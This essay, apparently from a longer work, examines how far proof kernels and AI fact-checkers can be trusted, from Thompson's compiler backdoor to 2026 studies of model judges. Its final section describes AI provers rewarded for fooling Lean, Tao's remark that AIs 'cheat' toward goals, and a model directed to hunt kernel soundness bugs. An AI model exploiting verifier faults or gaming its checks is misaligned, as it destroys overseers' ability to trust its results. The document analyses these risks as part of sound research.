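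A separate weakness in Hume's argument is that he treats every new doubt as a reason to lower one's confidence, even though an estimate can be too low as well as too high. Suppose a reader puts the chance that a proof is correct at 99%, then wonders whether she should have said 98% or 100%. If she finds these equally likely, the average is still 99%.

### A fault that reading the source cannot find

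Someone who reads a kernel assumes that her computer runs the program she read. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture that Unix co-creator Ken Thompson published in 1984, explains how this assumption can be false.

A compiler translates a program's source code into the machine code that a computer runs. The compiler is itself a program, often written in the language it translates, so programmers need an existing version to build a new one. Something can therefore pass from one version to the next without appearing in the source. Thompson gave a harmless example. In C, programmers can write "\v" for a certain control character, whose code is 11. Someone first has to put the number 11 into the compiler's source. Once they have compiled that source, they can replace the 11 with "\v", because the resulting compiler translates "\v" as 11. The number is then no longer in the source, but each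 new version of the compiler gets it from the version that compiled it.

An attacker can use the same effect:

1. She alters the compiler so that, when it translates the program that checks users' passwords, it adds a secret password of her own. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see this.
2. She makes a further alteration, so that when the compiler translates a compiler, it adds both alterations to the result.
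3. She builds the altered compiler, installs it, and deletes both alterations from the source.

Anyone who later uses the altered compiler to build a new one from the clean source gets another altered compiler. Reading the source of the compiler or the password program does not reveal the alteration. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code, and added that the alteration could be made at a lower level, even in the processor's built-in instructions.

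If we replace the password program with a proof kernel, the altered compiler could produce a kernel that accepts a particular false proof. A reader could understand all 5,000 lines of Lean's kernel perfectly and still be wrong about the program on her computer. However, the attacker must first tamper with the compiler, which an AI that only submits proofs has no opportunity to do.

David A. Wheeler proposed a defence in 2005, called diverse double-compiling, and developed it in a 2009 dissertation. It uses another compiler, from a different origin, to test the suspect one:

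1. Translate the suspect compiler's source with the other compiler. The result is a new compiler. Its machine code looks different from the suspect's, because the other compiler translates differently, but it should behave exactly as the source prescribes.
2. Use this new compiler to translate the same source again.
3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, it also behaves as the source prescribes. It and the new compiler should then produce identical output from identical input, so the two files in step 3 match. If the suspect contains Thompson's alteration, the file from step 2 lacks it and the comparison fails. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the large, widely used C compiler GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate corruption.

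The method needs the suspect compiler's full source, and that compiler must give the same output each time it translates the same input. The other compiler must be able to translate that source. It may have faults and even hidden alterations, as long as they don't affect this translation in a way that reproduces the suspect's own alteration. The user also has to trust the comparison and the computers it runs on. A match then shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source. Somebody still has to read the source, because the comparison won't detect a fault written there openly.

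Wheeler's defence greatly reduces one of the doubts, but it does not end the regress. After the test, the user no longer has to worry that someone corrupted a single compiler, only that someone corrupted two compilers from different origins in matching ways. She can make this less likely by choosing an obscure or very old compiler, or by writing one herself.

Faults in the layers beneath can also be accidental. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) describes a service that runs five proof assistants on remote virtual machines, simulated computers that keep hostile proof files away from the real ones. The paper also mentions a reported flaw in Linux's networking code that let a program escape from such a machine on researchers' test systems. The service avoids that route, but its users still depend on the software around the virtual machine.

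### Proof as a social process

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, gives a different reason for doubting checkers. They attacked program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that programs do what they should. Its supporters wanted programs to become as trustworthy as theorems. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis replied that these supporters misunderstood why people trust theorems.

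"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" describes a proof as a message from one mathematician to others. She explains it to a colleague, gives a talk, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal. If people find the result interesting, they restate it, simplify it, generalise it and use it in their own work, and they find mistakes along the way. Most theorems never receive this attention. The paper quotes Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, nearly all of which were ignored. Hume described a similar process in the section of the *Treatise* on repeated doubt. A mathematician's confidence in a proof grows each time he goes over it, grows further when his friends approve, and is greatest when the learned world accepts it.

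DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to discuss informally or borrow lemmas from. They concluded that such proofs can't earn trust the way theorems do, even if a machine checks them. They also pointed out that what people want from a program starts as an informal idea. A person has to turn that idea into a formal requirement, and no proof covers that step.

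Pollack answers the complaint about length by saying that people can direct the same scrutiny at the checker. But using a theorem also tests whether it is the right theorem. If a result conflicts with something else mathematicians know, they notice, and sometimes find a wrong definition that scrutiny of the kernel could not reveal.

### Theorems, programs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer agreed that program verification could not deliver what its supporters promised, but rejected the social explanation. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he argued that a proof's validity doesn't depend on who accepts it, since a community can accept a bad proof and ignore a good one. He objected instead that a proof concerns abstract objects, while a running program is a physical process. We can prove that a program computes the right answer on an ideal machine, but we can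 learn only by observation whether a real machine behaves like the ideal one. No proof can therefore guarantee what the program will do when it runs.

Ten computer scientists signed a letter condemning the article as ill-informed and dangerous. Much of the anger was over whether anyone had claimed that a proof could guarantee how a physical machine will behave, because people who verify programs know that hardware fails.

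Fetzer's argument matters much less for theorems than for programs. The Riemann hypothesis isn't about any machine, so the only physical event that matters is the checking of a proof. A random hardware fault would cause a false proof to be accepted only if it turned a rejection into an acceptance. If that happened once in a million runs, it would happen on two independent machines once in a trillion, so the user can make this doubt as small as she likes by repeating the check. A proof that a program won't crash also relies on a description of the machine that will run it, and rerunning the proof checker doesn't test that description.

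People who verify programs now often state this limit themselves. Nagashima reports that Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude to produce machine-checked proofs that code in 123 open-source libraries would not crash. The proofs cover 239 of the points where other programs call that code. Few people will read them, and DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis would not have expected them to be worth much. But Anthropic's report states the assumptions about execution and the bounds on inputs, and lists the adequacy of its specifications and machine models among its limitations.

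Leaving such limits unstated can lead to legal disputes. In his history *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes VIPER, a microprocessor that researchers at Britain's Ministry of Defence designed for safety-critical systems in the 1980s. Its promoters advertised a mathematical proof that the chip was correct. Critics objected that the proof covered only some of the steps between the specification and the physical chip. A company that had invested in the design sued the ministry, but went out of business before a court could decide what "proof" meant.

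### OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts

In 2026 the dispute over proof as a social process returned on a much larger scale. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts about 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased AI model had produced the results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%.

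OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for some of the results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI claimed to have formalised 300 main results, which would be 42% of 722. DeMillo and Lipton give 162 papers, which is 22% of the manuscripts but 44% of the problems. The sources may be counting different things, but by any of these counts, most of the manuscripts had no machine-checked proof of their main result.

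OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit.

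According to the blogger thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*, the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. The withdrawals are therefore evidence about unchecked AI mathematics and don't show that a proof kernel failed. If anything, they favour formal checking, since a kernel would reject a step with the wrong sign unless the kernel itself was faulty.

### The three objections of 2026

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, answered the release in November, 47 years after their paper with Perlis. They call the release "industrial pollution" of mathematics and object to relying on machine-checked proofs on three grounds, which they label specification, regress and utility.

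**Specification.** Before a machine can check a proof, someone has to translate the problem into formal definitions, and the translation may be wrong. DeMillo and Lipton illustrate this with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces:

V − E + F = 2

Euler's formula states that a polyhedron's vertices minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. A cube fits, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Euler had in mind solids without holes or cavities, and mathematicians took about a century to work out a definition that excluded the others. An AI could similarly prove something about the wrong objects, and the kernel would accept the proof.

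This objection is correct, and the defenders of kernels accept it. Pollack already left it to a person to read the statement. But the example doesn't favour human checking as much as DeMillo and Lipton suggest, because the faulty proof they describe was a human one. If Euler had had to give a formal definition that included picture frames, the formula would have been false, and a sound kernel would have rejected every proof of it. People still have to look for definitions that make the theorem true but uninteresting, because the kernel can't detect them.

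DeMillo and Lipton list what a mathematician must trust to accept one of OpenAI's machine-checked papers: the language model's reasoning, the software that translated it into Lean code, the Lean compiler, and the engineers who wrote the kernel. They cite Thompson's lecture and call his paradox "inescapable", but do not discuss Wheeler's reply.

The list is too long, because the model's reasoning and the translation of its proof are outside the trusted computing base if the formal statement is the right one. The compiler and the kernel do belong on it. DeMillo and Lipton support their worry about the kernel with recent soundness bugs. They say a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, got past both Lean's kernel and nanoda. These bugs are better evidence against kernels than Thompson's attack, because people have actually found them.

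They add that shared libraries make any such fault more dangerous. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so if one false theorem enters a library that also contains the means to refute it, anything becomes provable. Thousands of later results may depend on the fault. They call this a "Single Point of Collapse".

The literature that mathematicians read has the same logical problem. It certainly contains false theorems, and mathematics survives because people rarely follow a mistake to an absurd conclusion without noticing. An automated prover might not flag the absurdity, and might even use the contradiction as the easiest route to its goal, so false lemmas become more worrying as AI systems write more of the library. But a formal library records exactly which results depend on which, so a computer can find everything that rests on a false one. In the ordinary literature,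 somebody has to work out by hand which other papers a mistake affects, as with OpenAI's three withdrawn papers.

DeMillo and Lipton also ask what use a machine-checked proof would be if the specification were right and the kernel had no faults. A proof that nobody can read gives one bit of information, verified or not verified. They think a proof is valuable because other people can learn its methods and use them elsewhere. They write that a proof's utility is "effectively zero" if a graduate student can't get a new idea from it.

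This complaint is about understanding, and a proof can be correct without anyone understanding it. How much the difference matters depends on what the person wants. A reliable yes or no is very useful to an engineer who needs to know whether a program can crash, but of little use to a mathematician who wants to know why a theorem is true. She may reasonably say that OpenAI hasn't given her what she wanted, but she would still have no reason to think the theorem false.

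Someone who gives up on understanding a proof has to examine its statement more carefully, though, because she isn't following the argument and so won't notice a wrong definition that way.

The manuscripts may also not be as useless as DeMillo and Lipton think. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, searched 38 of the 372 problem families for new methods, on the view that a proof is a store of methods as well as a certificate. Xie describes using a lemma from one manuscript, about the size of logical circuits, to prove a more general result in a separate paper. This is the sort of reuse DeMillo and Lipton ask for. But an AI did the initial reading of each family, nobody had peer-reviewed the manuscripts, and Xie did not run any of the Lean proofs. Xie's report is therefore weak evidence that people can learn from the release, and no evidence that its theorems are true.

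DeMillo and Lipton propose that a company that thinks its AI has solved an important problem send someone to present the result at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts. The speaker would defend the definitions and answer questions. This would be a good way to find out whether anyone understands the proof and whether the formal statement is the intended one, but a poor way to check 200 pages of argument, because the speaker could explain every idea well and still miss a sign error.

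DeMillo and Lipton do not want to ban machine-checked proofs, despite the tone of their paper. They accept a Lean verification as one reason to believe a result, alongside public examination and later use. But they reject the claim on Lean's home page that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". They are right to reject it, because anyone who relies on a kernel must still believe some things about programmers, compilers and machines that nobody has proved.

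### Where to spend human attention

The release also shows why human readers can't realistically replace kernels. A referee who took a month over each manuscript would need 60 years to review all 722. Lee notes that long technical papers can take years to review. Lee also reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor.

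Formal checking had covered too little of the release to replace that work. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant. Infobae reports that only one was formally verified. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without Lean proofs. Only a careful reader will catch a mistake in those manuscripts, so poor readability makes them harder to check as well as to understand.

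Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which would have let mathematicians leave the proof steps to the kernel and spend their time on the statements. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish, but the group stressed that its involvement did not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

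## The view that a fallible AI fact-checker is worth using

Most of what people ask AI systems about has no proof for a kernel to check, because no set of axioms implies who won an election or what a drug does to the liver. Somebody has to compare such claims with records, which is slow. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid about $4 per biography to have people check short AI-written biographies against Wikipedia, because the biographies contained an average of between 26 and 41 separate facts.

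An AI fact-checker can do this for much less, and it doesn't have to be very reliable to be useful. By the formula in the first section, the checker's acceptance of a claim lowers the odds that the claim is wrong whenever it accepts wrong claims less often than right ones. A user can estimate how much the odds fall by running the checker on claims already known to be true or false, then decide whether the remaining error is small enough for her purpose. On this view, the regress of trust is no reason to do without a checker, because she doesn't need one that is beyond doubt.

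The argument holds only if the checker and the AI it checks go wrong on different claims. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 claims in 100 wrong. A checker that misses a fifth of those errors leaves 2. But a checker with the same false beliefs as the chatbot may accept all 10, however good it is at catching other mistakes.

### One paragraph through a fact-checker

Systems differ in detail, but most follow roughly the same steps. Take this short text about Ken Thompson, whose lecture on compilers we met in the last section:

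> Ken Thompson co-created Unix at Bell Labs. In 1984 he published a lecture on how a compiler can hide a secret password, and he won the Turing Award for it.

The last claim is false. Thompson and Dennis Ritchie won the Turing Award for their work on Unix, and Thompson gave the lecture when he accepted the award.

1. *Split the text into claims.* A language model might produce five: Thompson co-created Unix; he did so at Bell Labs; he published a lecture in 1984; it was about how a compiler can hide a secret password; he won the Turing Award for it. If the model shortens the last claim to "he won the Turing Award", the mistake disappears, and the later steps can't find it.
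2. *Make each claim self-contained.* The system will check each claim separately, so "he" has to become "Ken Thompson" and "it" has to become "his 1984 lecture". A model that takes "it" to mean Unix will produce a true claim that the text didn't make.
3. *Search for evidence.* The results may be about someone else, such as the Ken Thompson who ran the American bank Wachovia. *R2VC* (2026), which describes a modular fact-checker, lists passages about a similarly named subject as the most common kind of retrieval failure.
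4. *Judge each claim.* A model reads what the search found and decides whether it supports the claim. Many pages call Thompson's talk his "Turing Award lecture", which a careless judge could take to mean that the lecture won the award. If the search found nothing relevant, the judge should say that it can't tell, but it may guess.
5. *Combine the verdicts.* If everything has worked, four of the five claims have support and the text scores 80%.

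FActScore combines verdicts this way, giving every claim equal weight. The score can mislead a reader who wanted to know why Thompson won the award, because the text is mostly right but gets that reason wrong. The score also ignores omissions, so leaving out Ritchie does not lower it.

A stricter rule would accept a text only if every claim passes, but the chance of wrongly rejecting a true text then grows with the number of claims. ChatGPT's biographies in FActScore averaged about 35 claims. If a checker accepts 90% of true claims, and its errors are independent, a biography with 35 true claims has a 2.5% chance of passing. For long texts, it is usually better to show the reader the verdict on each claim.

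### From FActScore to current systems

Min and colleagues asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Human annotators found support in Wikipedia for 42.5% of the claims by InstructGPT, 58.3% of those by ChatGPT and 71.5% of those by Perplexity, which could search the web. They then automated the judging by retrieving Wikipedia passages and asking a language model whether each claim was true. For each system, some version of this checker came within two percentage points of the human score.

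That figure is about averages, in which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. Labelling claims at random would give a score of 50%, only 7.5 points from InstructGPT's true score, but random labels don't help anyone check a particular claim. The version that used ChatGPT as its judge was better on individual claims than the version with the best averages for InstructGPT and ChatGPT. When the ChatGPT judge was wrong, it had usually accepted an unsupported claim, so its errors didn't cancel out.

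Google DeepMind's SAFE (2024) checks facts against the web instead of Wikipedia. As *SAGE* (2025) describes it, SAFE uses a language model to split a long answer into individual facts, sends Google Search a query for each, and reasons about the results. *Long-form factuality in large language models*, the paper that introduced it, ran SAFE on about 16,000 facts that FActScore's annotators had labelled, and SAFE agreed with them on 72%. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76 and with the annotators in 19. The annotators were at a disadvantage because they had used only Wikipedia, but SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much. If both were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right about 93% of the time and the annotators about 77%. These are upper limits, because the researchers didn't recheck the agreements.

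The choice of source matters most for rejections. *FactAlign* (2024) followed SAFE's procedure but searched Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts of supported facts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but its counts of unsupported facts correlated at only 0.82. We would expect this difference if facts are often labeled "unsupported" just because the evidence is somewhere the system didn't search.

SAFE does much worse on difficult material. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested it in *DeepFact* on 621 claims from reports that AI research tools had written on specialist subjects, and it was right on 55.9%. SAFE reads the snippets that a search engine returns, but the evidence for a specialist claim may be spread across a whole paper. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the documents and asks follow-up questions about them. It was right on 83.4% with the same underlying model, GPT-4.1,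 and on 87.2% with GPT-5.

A checker's accuracy doesn't show how likely the claims it accepts are to be right. We can use the published precision and recall to estimate how often each checker accepted right and wrong claims. The last column assumes that 27% of claims are wrong before checking, because about 27% of the claims that the researchers had not deliberately altered were unsupported. GPT-Researcher is an AI research tool that the researchers repurposed as a checker.

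| Checker | Right claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted | Error among accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (GPT-4.1) | 41% | 20% | 15% |
| GPT-Researcher (GPT-4.1) | 99% | 78% | 23% |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 88% | 24% | 9% |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 92% | 20% | 8% |

GPT-Researcher is more accurate than SAFE, 69% against 56%, but its acceptance is weaker evidence that a claim is right, because it accepts nearly everything. SAFE rejects more than half of the right claims and accepts about as many wrong ones as the best checker does. Many of the wrong claims in the test were deliberately altered by the researchers, so the rates for natural mistakes may differ. Still, relying only on claims that the best checker accepts seems to cut the error rate by more than two-thirds, which is useful but far less assurance than a proof kernel is meant to provide.

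AI fact-checking also costs more than its supporters suggest. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

Deciding whether a given document supports a statement is easier, because it requires no searching. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86 out of 100 on this task in *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), on a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported statements. That model and GPT-5 are both more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

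A better model doesn't help much when nobody has yet published the evidence. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began putting the claims it was investigating to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before it published its own findings. It counted 39 major errors in five months, many of them about AI-generated images and breaking news. Full Fact didn't pick typical claims, so the count doesn't give a general error rate. Some chatbots later corrected themselves, but often by citing Full Fact's article, so they were relying on human fact-checkers.

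### Whether models make the same mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same text, so one would expect them to make some of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. With three wrong options, independent guesses would match a third of the time. Across pairs drawn from 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time. On a larger set, with 349 models and usually ten options, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Matches were more common between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

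Some of this may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer, and Kim and colleagues will count it as a shared mistake. That would also make accurate models look more alike. But the key would have to be wrong very often to explain the whole gap.

Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers by comparing them with their own. When both models made the same mistake, the judge marked the answer correct. As a result, every judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had itself got wrong.

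Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges prefer models that resemble them even when they mark answers without giving their own. Counting agreements would not measure resemblance well, since two accurate models agree often simply by being right. So they used a measure of the form

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

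Suppose two models are each right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. If they really agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. Models that err independently score 0, and models that always agree score 1. (The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each option.)

Nine judges then marked free-form answers from 39 models. Each judge gave higher marks to the models most similar to it, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore not enough to make its errors independent. The researchers also found that more capable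 models made more similar mistakes.

These judges relied on what they had learned in training, so searching for evidence should help. In FActScore, ChatGPT without search estimated that 90% of the claims in its own biographies were true, while the human estimate was 58%. It also rated Perplexity's more accurate biographies lower than its own. Its estimate for its own biographies fell to 65% when it could read Wikipedia passages. Shared beliefs may not fully explain these results, since a different model without search also rated Perplexity lowest. Search also removes only some of the shared error, because an AI and its checker can both read the same misleading page.

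Judges can also agree on a wrong answer because it looks good. Studies since 2023 have found that model judges tend to favour answers that are longer, appear in a certain position, or have a confident tone or impressive references. Developers can correct for some of this, for instance by showing the judge the answers in both orders. But an AI that learns from a judge's verdicts may learn to look authoritative before it learns to be right, because looking authoritative is easier. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes a 2026 study by the startup Forum AI of over 3,100 chatbot answers about the news. In that study, the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried factual errors.

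### What verdicts do to the people who read them

A checker helps someone only if she ends up with truer beliefs. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested whether fact-checks have this effect in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023; published in PNAS in 2024). They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw no fact-checks, some saw human ones, some saw ChatGPT's, and some could choose whether to see ChatGPT's.

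ChatGPT 3.5 called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other 2. It did badly on the 20 true headlines, calling 3 true and 4 false and remaining unsure about 13.

The researchers measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines that a person believes minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −10.0 to +0.9, so they may have had no effect. The effects were clearer on particular headlines. Belief fell by 12.8 points for the 4 of 20 true headlines that ChatGPT called false, and rose by 9.1 points for the 2 of 20 false headlines that it was unsure about. Together, these changes account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. When the researchers measured sharing instead of belief, human fact-checks raised discernment by 9 points and ChatGPT's made almost no difference.

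This experiment is good evidence that people can act on a checker's mistakes, and that they may read "unsure" as mild support. It's weaker evidence about AI fact-checking in general, because this checker gave people little useful guidance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, puts ChatGPT's accuracy on these headlines at 52%, counting "unsure" as wrong. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the AI was always right, and participants' accuracy on factual claims rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. So a good checker can help a lot, though participants were still wrong a fifth of the time.

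Specialists may handle bad verdicts better. Huang and colleagues asked researchers with PhD-level expertise to judge claims in their own fields, then review an AI's verdicts and reasons. Experts kept their view about 83% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong, and changed their minds about 80% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right. But when both had been wrong, none of the experts found the mistake.

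Outside experiments, the largest use of AI fact-checkers is probably on the social network X, where people reply to a post by asking the chatbot Grok whether it is true. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, counts 1.67 million fact-checking requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. X also has Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections and rate each other's. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, compared Grok with Community Notes on 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok about in early 2026. Only 3.3% of the posts displayed a community note, while Grok had answered most of the queries, typically within seconds. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it said the post was true about half the time. Community Notes can't display such a confirmation.

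The case for a fallible checker is strongest here, because most of these posts would otherwise have gone unchecked. But only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so most readers had to trust the answer without one. AI checks may also replace human ones. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites preliminary findings that people used Community Notes less after the two chatbots launched. Nobody has shown that the chatbots caused this, but if they did, the posts that lost a human check should count against the chatbots.

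X has let AI systems write community notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and AI write notes, with only people rating them. X displays a note when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) credits the AI writers with supporting 86% growth in the notes that X displays.

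Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one such writer for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically central raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher. The advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and faster on the right. X displayed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human notes, but AI writers could start only after enough users had flagged a post, and late notes get fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than the human notes.

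These ratings measure whether people found a note helpful, so a wrong note that sounds neutral and cites respectable sources might be rated highly. Requiring agreement across political lines guards against partisan notes, but not against a mistake that both sides find plausible. The AI's notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which also caused many of the errors Full Fact recorded.

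### Who checks the answer key

The case for a fallible checker assumes that we can measure its error rate. That requires a set of claims with the right answers attached. A mathematician can write down a false equation and see whether a kernel accepts it. For most factual claims, the right answers come from human annotators or other models, and both make mistakes too.

Mistakes in the answers can make a checker look worse or better than it is. Suppose each claim is either true or false, the checker is wrong on a share c of them and the answer key on a share e. If their errors are independent, they disagree on a share

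c(1 − e) + e(1 − c)

If the checker is wrong on 5% of claims and the answer key on 7%, and their errors are independent, they disagree on about 11% of claims. This makes the checker's error rate look more than twice as high as it is. But if the checker is wrong only where the key is also wrong, they disagree on just 2%, and the checker looks better than it is. A person who sees only the disagreements can't tell which has happened. Shared mistakes are more dangerous because they make a bad checker look good.

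A 7% error rate in the answer key is realistic. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and ran four language models on them. Two people then inspected the 344 examples where a model disagreed with the human label and three AI judges approved of the model's reasoning. The label was wrong in 117, the model was wrong in 68, and 159 had no clear answer. Fixing the labels and removing the ambiguous examples moved MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, from second place to fifth among nine. The true number of bad labels is probably higher than 117, because the two people didn't inspect examples where all four models agreed with the label.

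The same problem affects many attempts to clean up an answer key. Huang and colleagues found that DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels in an older benchmark of scientific claims. After reviewing the disagreements, they raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7%. Many of the old labels may have been wrong. But a review that covers only disagreements can raise a checker's score and never lower it, because it skips claims that both the checker and the key got wrong. SAFE's 76 wins out of 100 have the same limitation.

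Experts don't reliably end the regress either. In Huang and colleagues' study, specialists working alone were right on only 60.8% of the hidden test claims, whose answers the researchers knew. About 84% of those claims were false, so rejecting every claim would have been more accurate. After three rounds of reviewing AI verdicts, the specialists' accuracy was 90.9%. The most accurate labels therefore came from people who had help from AI fact-checkers, and those labels were then used to grade AI fact-checkers.

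Professional fact-checkers also disagree with one another. Wack and Warren cite a test by Renault, Mosleh and Rand in which three professionals rated 188 posts. Grok agreed with a professional 57.9% of the time, and the professionals agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. This could mean that Grok is about as good as a professional, or that the ratings are too inconsistent to show how good anyone is. Claims on social media are often vague, and two careful people may disagree about whether a post is false or merely misleading.

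Researchers increasingly use models to produce the answers, which adds another checker to the series. In *PremiseCheck* (2026), a study of errors in peer reviews, experts identified incorrect comments and GPT-5.5 sorted them by type of mistake. Two of the researchers then sorted 178 of the comments again without seeing the model's labels, and they disagreed with each other on 38. Forum AI graded the chatbots in its news study with its own AI model, built with help from foreign-policy experts. Its chief executive complained that AI companies "are essentially grading their own homework". An outside grader removes that conflict of interest, but the study's error rates still depend on how often the grader is wrong.

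Researchers can avoid depending on annotators by planting the errors themselves. A researcher who changes the year in a well-supported sentence can be nearly certain that the result is false, even if she isn't an expert on the subject. Huang and colleagues made most of their hidden test claims this way. A checker's score on planted errors is therefore fairly trustworthy, but it may not carry over to the mistakes that AI systems make on their own. The researchers modelled the planted errors on real mistakes from a pilot study to make them realistic, so they could copy only the kinds of mistake that somebody had already caught.

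## Whether proof kernels hold up against AI provers

Proof kernels gained a reputation for reliability when their users were people who wanted correct proofs. Such users may make thousands of mistakes, but they don't look for ones the kernel will miss, and they would report it if Lean accepted something absurd. Companies now train AI systems to write proofs by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded. The reward often depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof, so a false proof that Lean accepts is rewarded as much as a correct one.

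Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI is much better at sounding right than at being right, and that if you give AIs a goal, "they will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal". A kernel takes care of the first problem, because persuasive writing makes no difference to a type check. The second is the point in dispute, because years of honest proofs tell us little about how soon a cheating AI would find a fault in a kernel. (In a lecture in October, which The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports, Tao raised a worry that even a perfect kernel wouldn't remove. He called further "blind optimization" of problem-solving harmful to mathematics.)

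### Searching for faults on purpose

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search several proof checkers for soundness bugs. The goal was a proof of False, the standard contradiction, from which every other statement follows. The model found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. It found two in nanoda, the independent checker that users can run alongside Lean's kernel, and one in lean4lean, Carneiro's checker for Lean.

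The model had better expert hints for Rocq, so this doesn't show that Lean's kernel is sounder than Rocq's. Lean's clean result also didn't last. Between late July and mid-September, Lean's developers released fixes for at least eight faults they classed as soundness issues, and people had found at least five of them with the help of AI.

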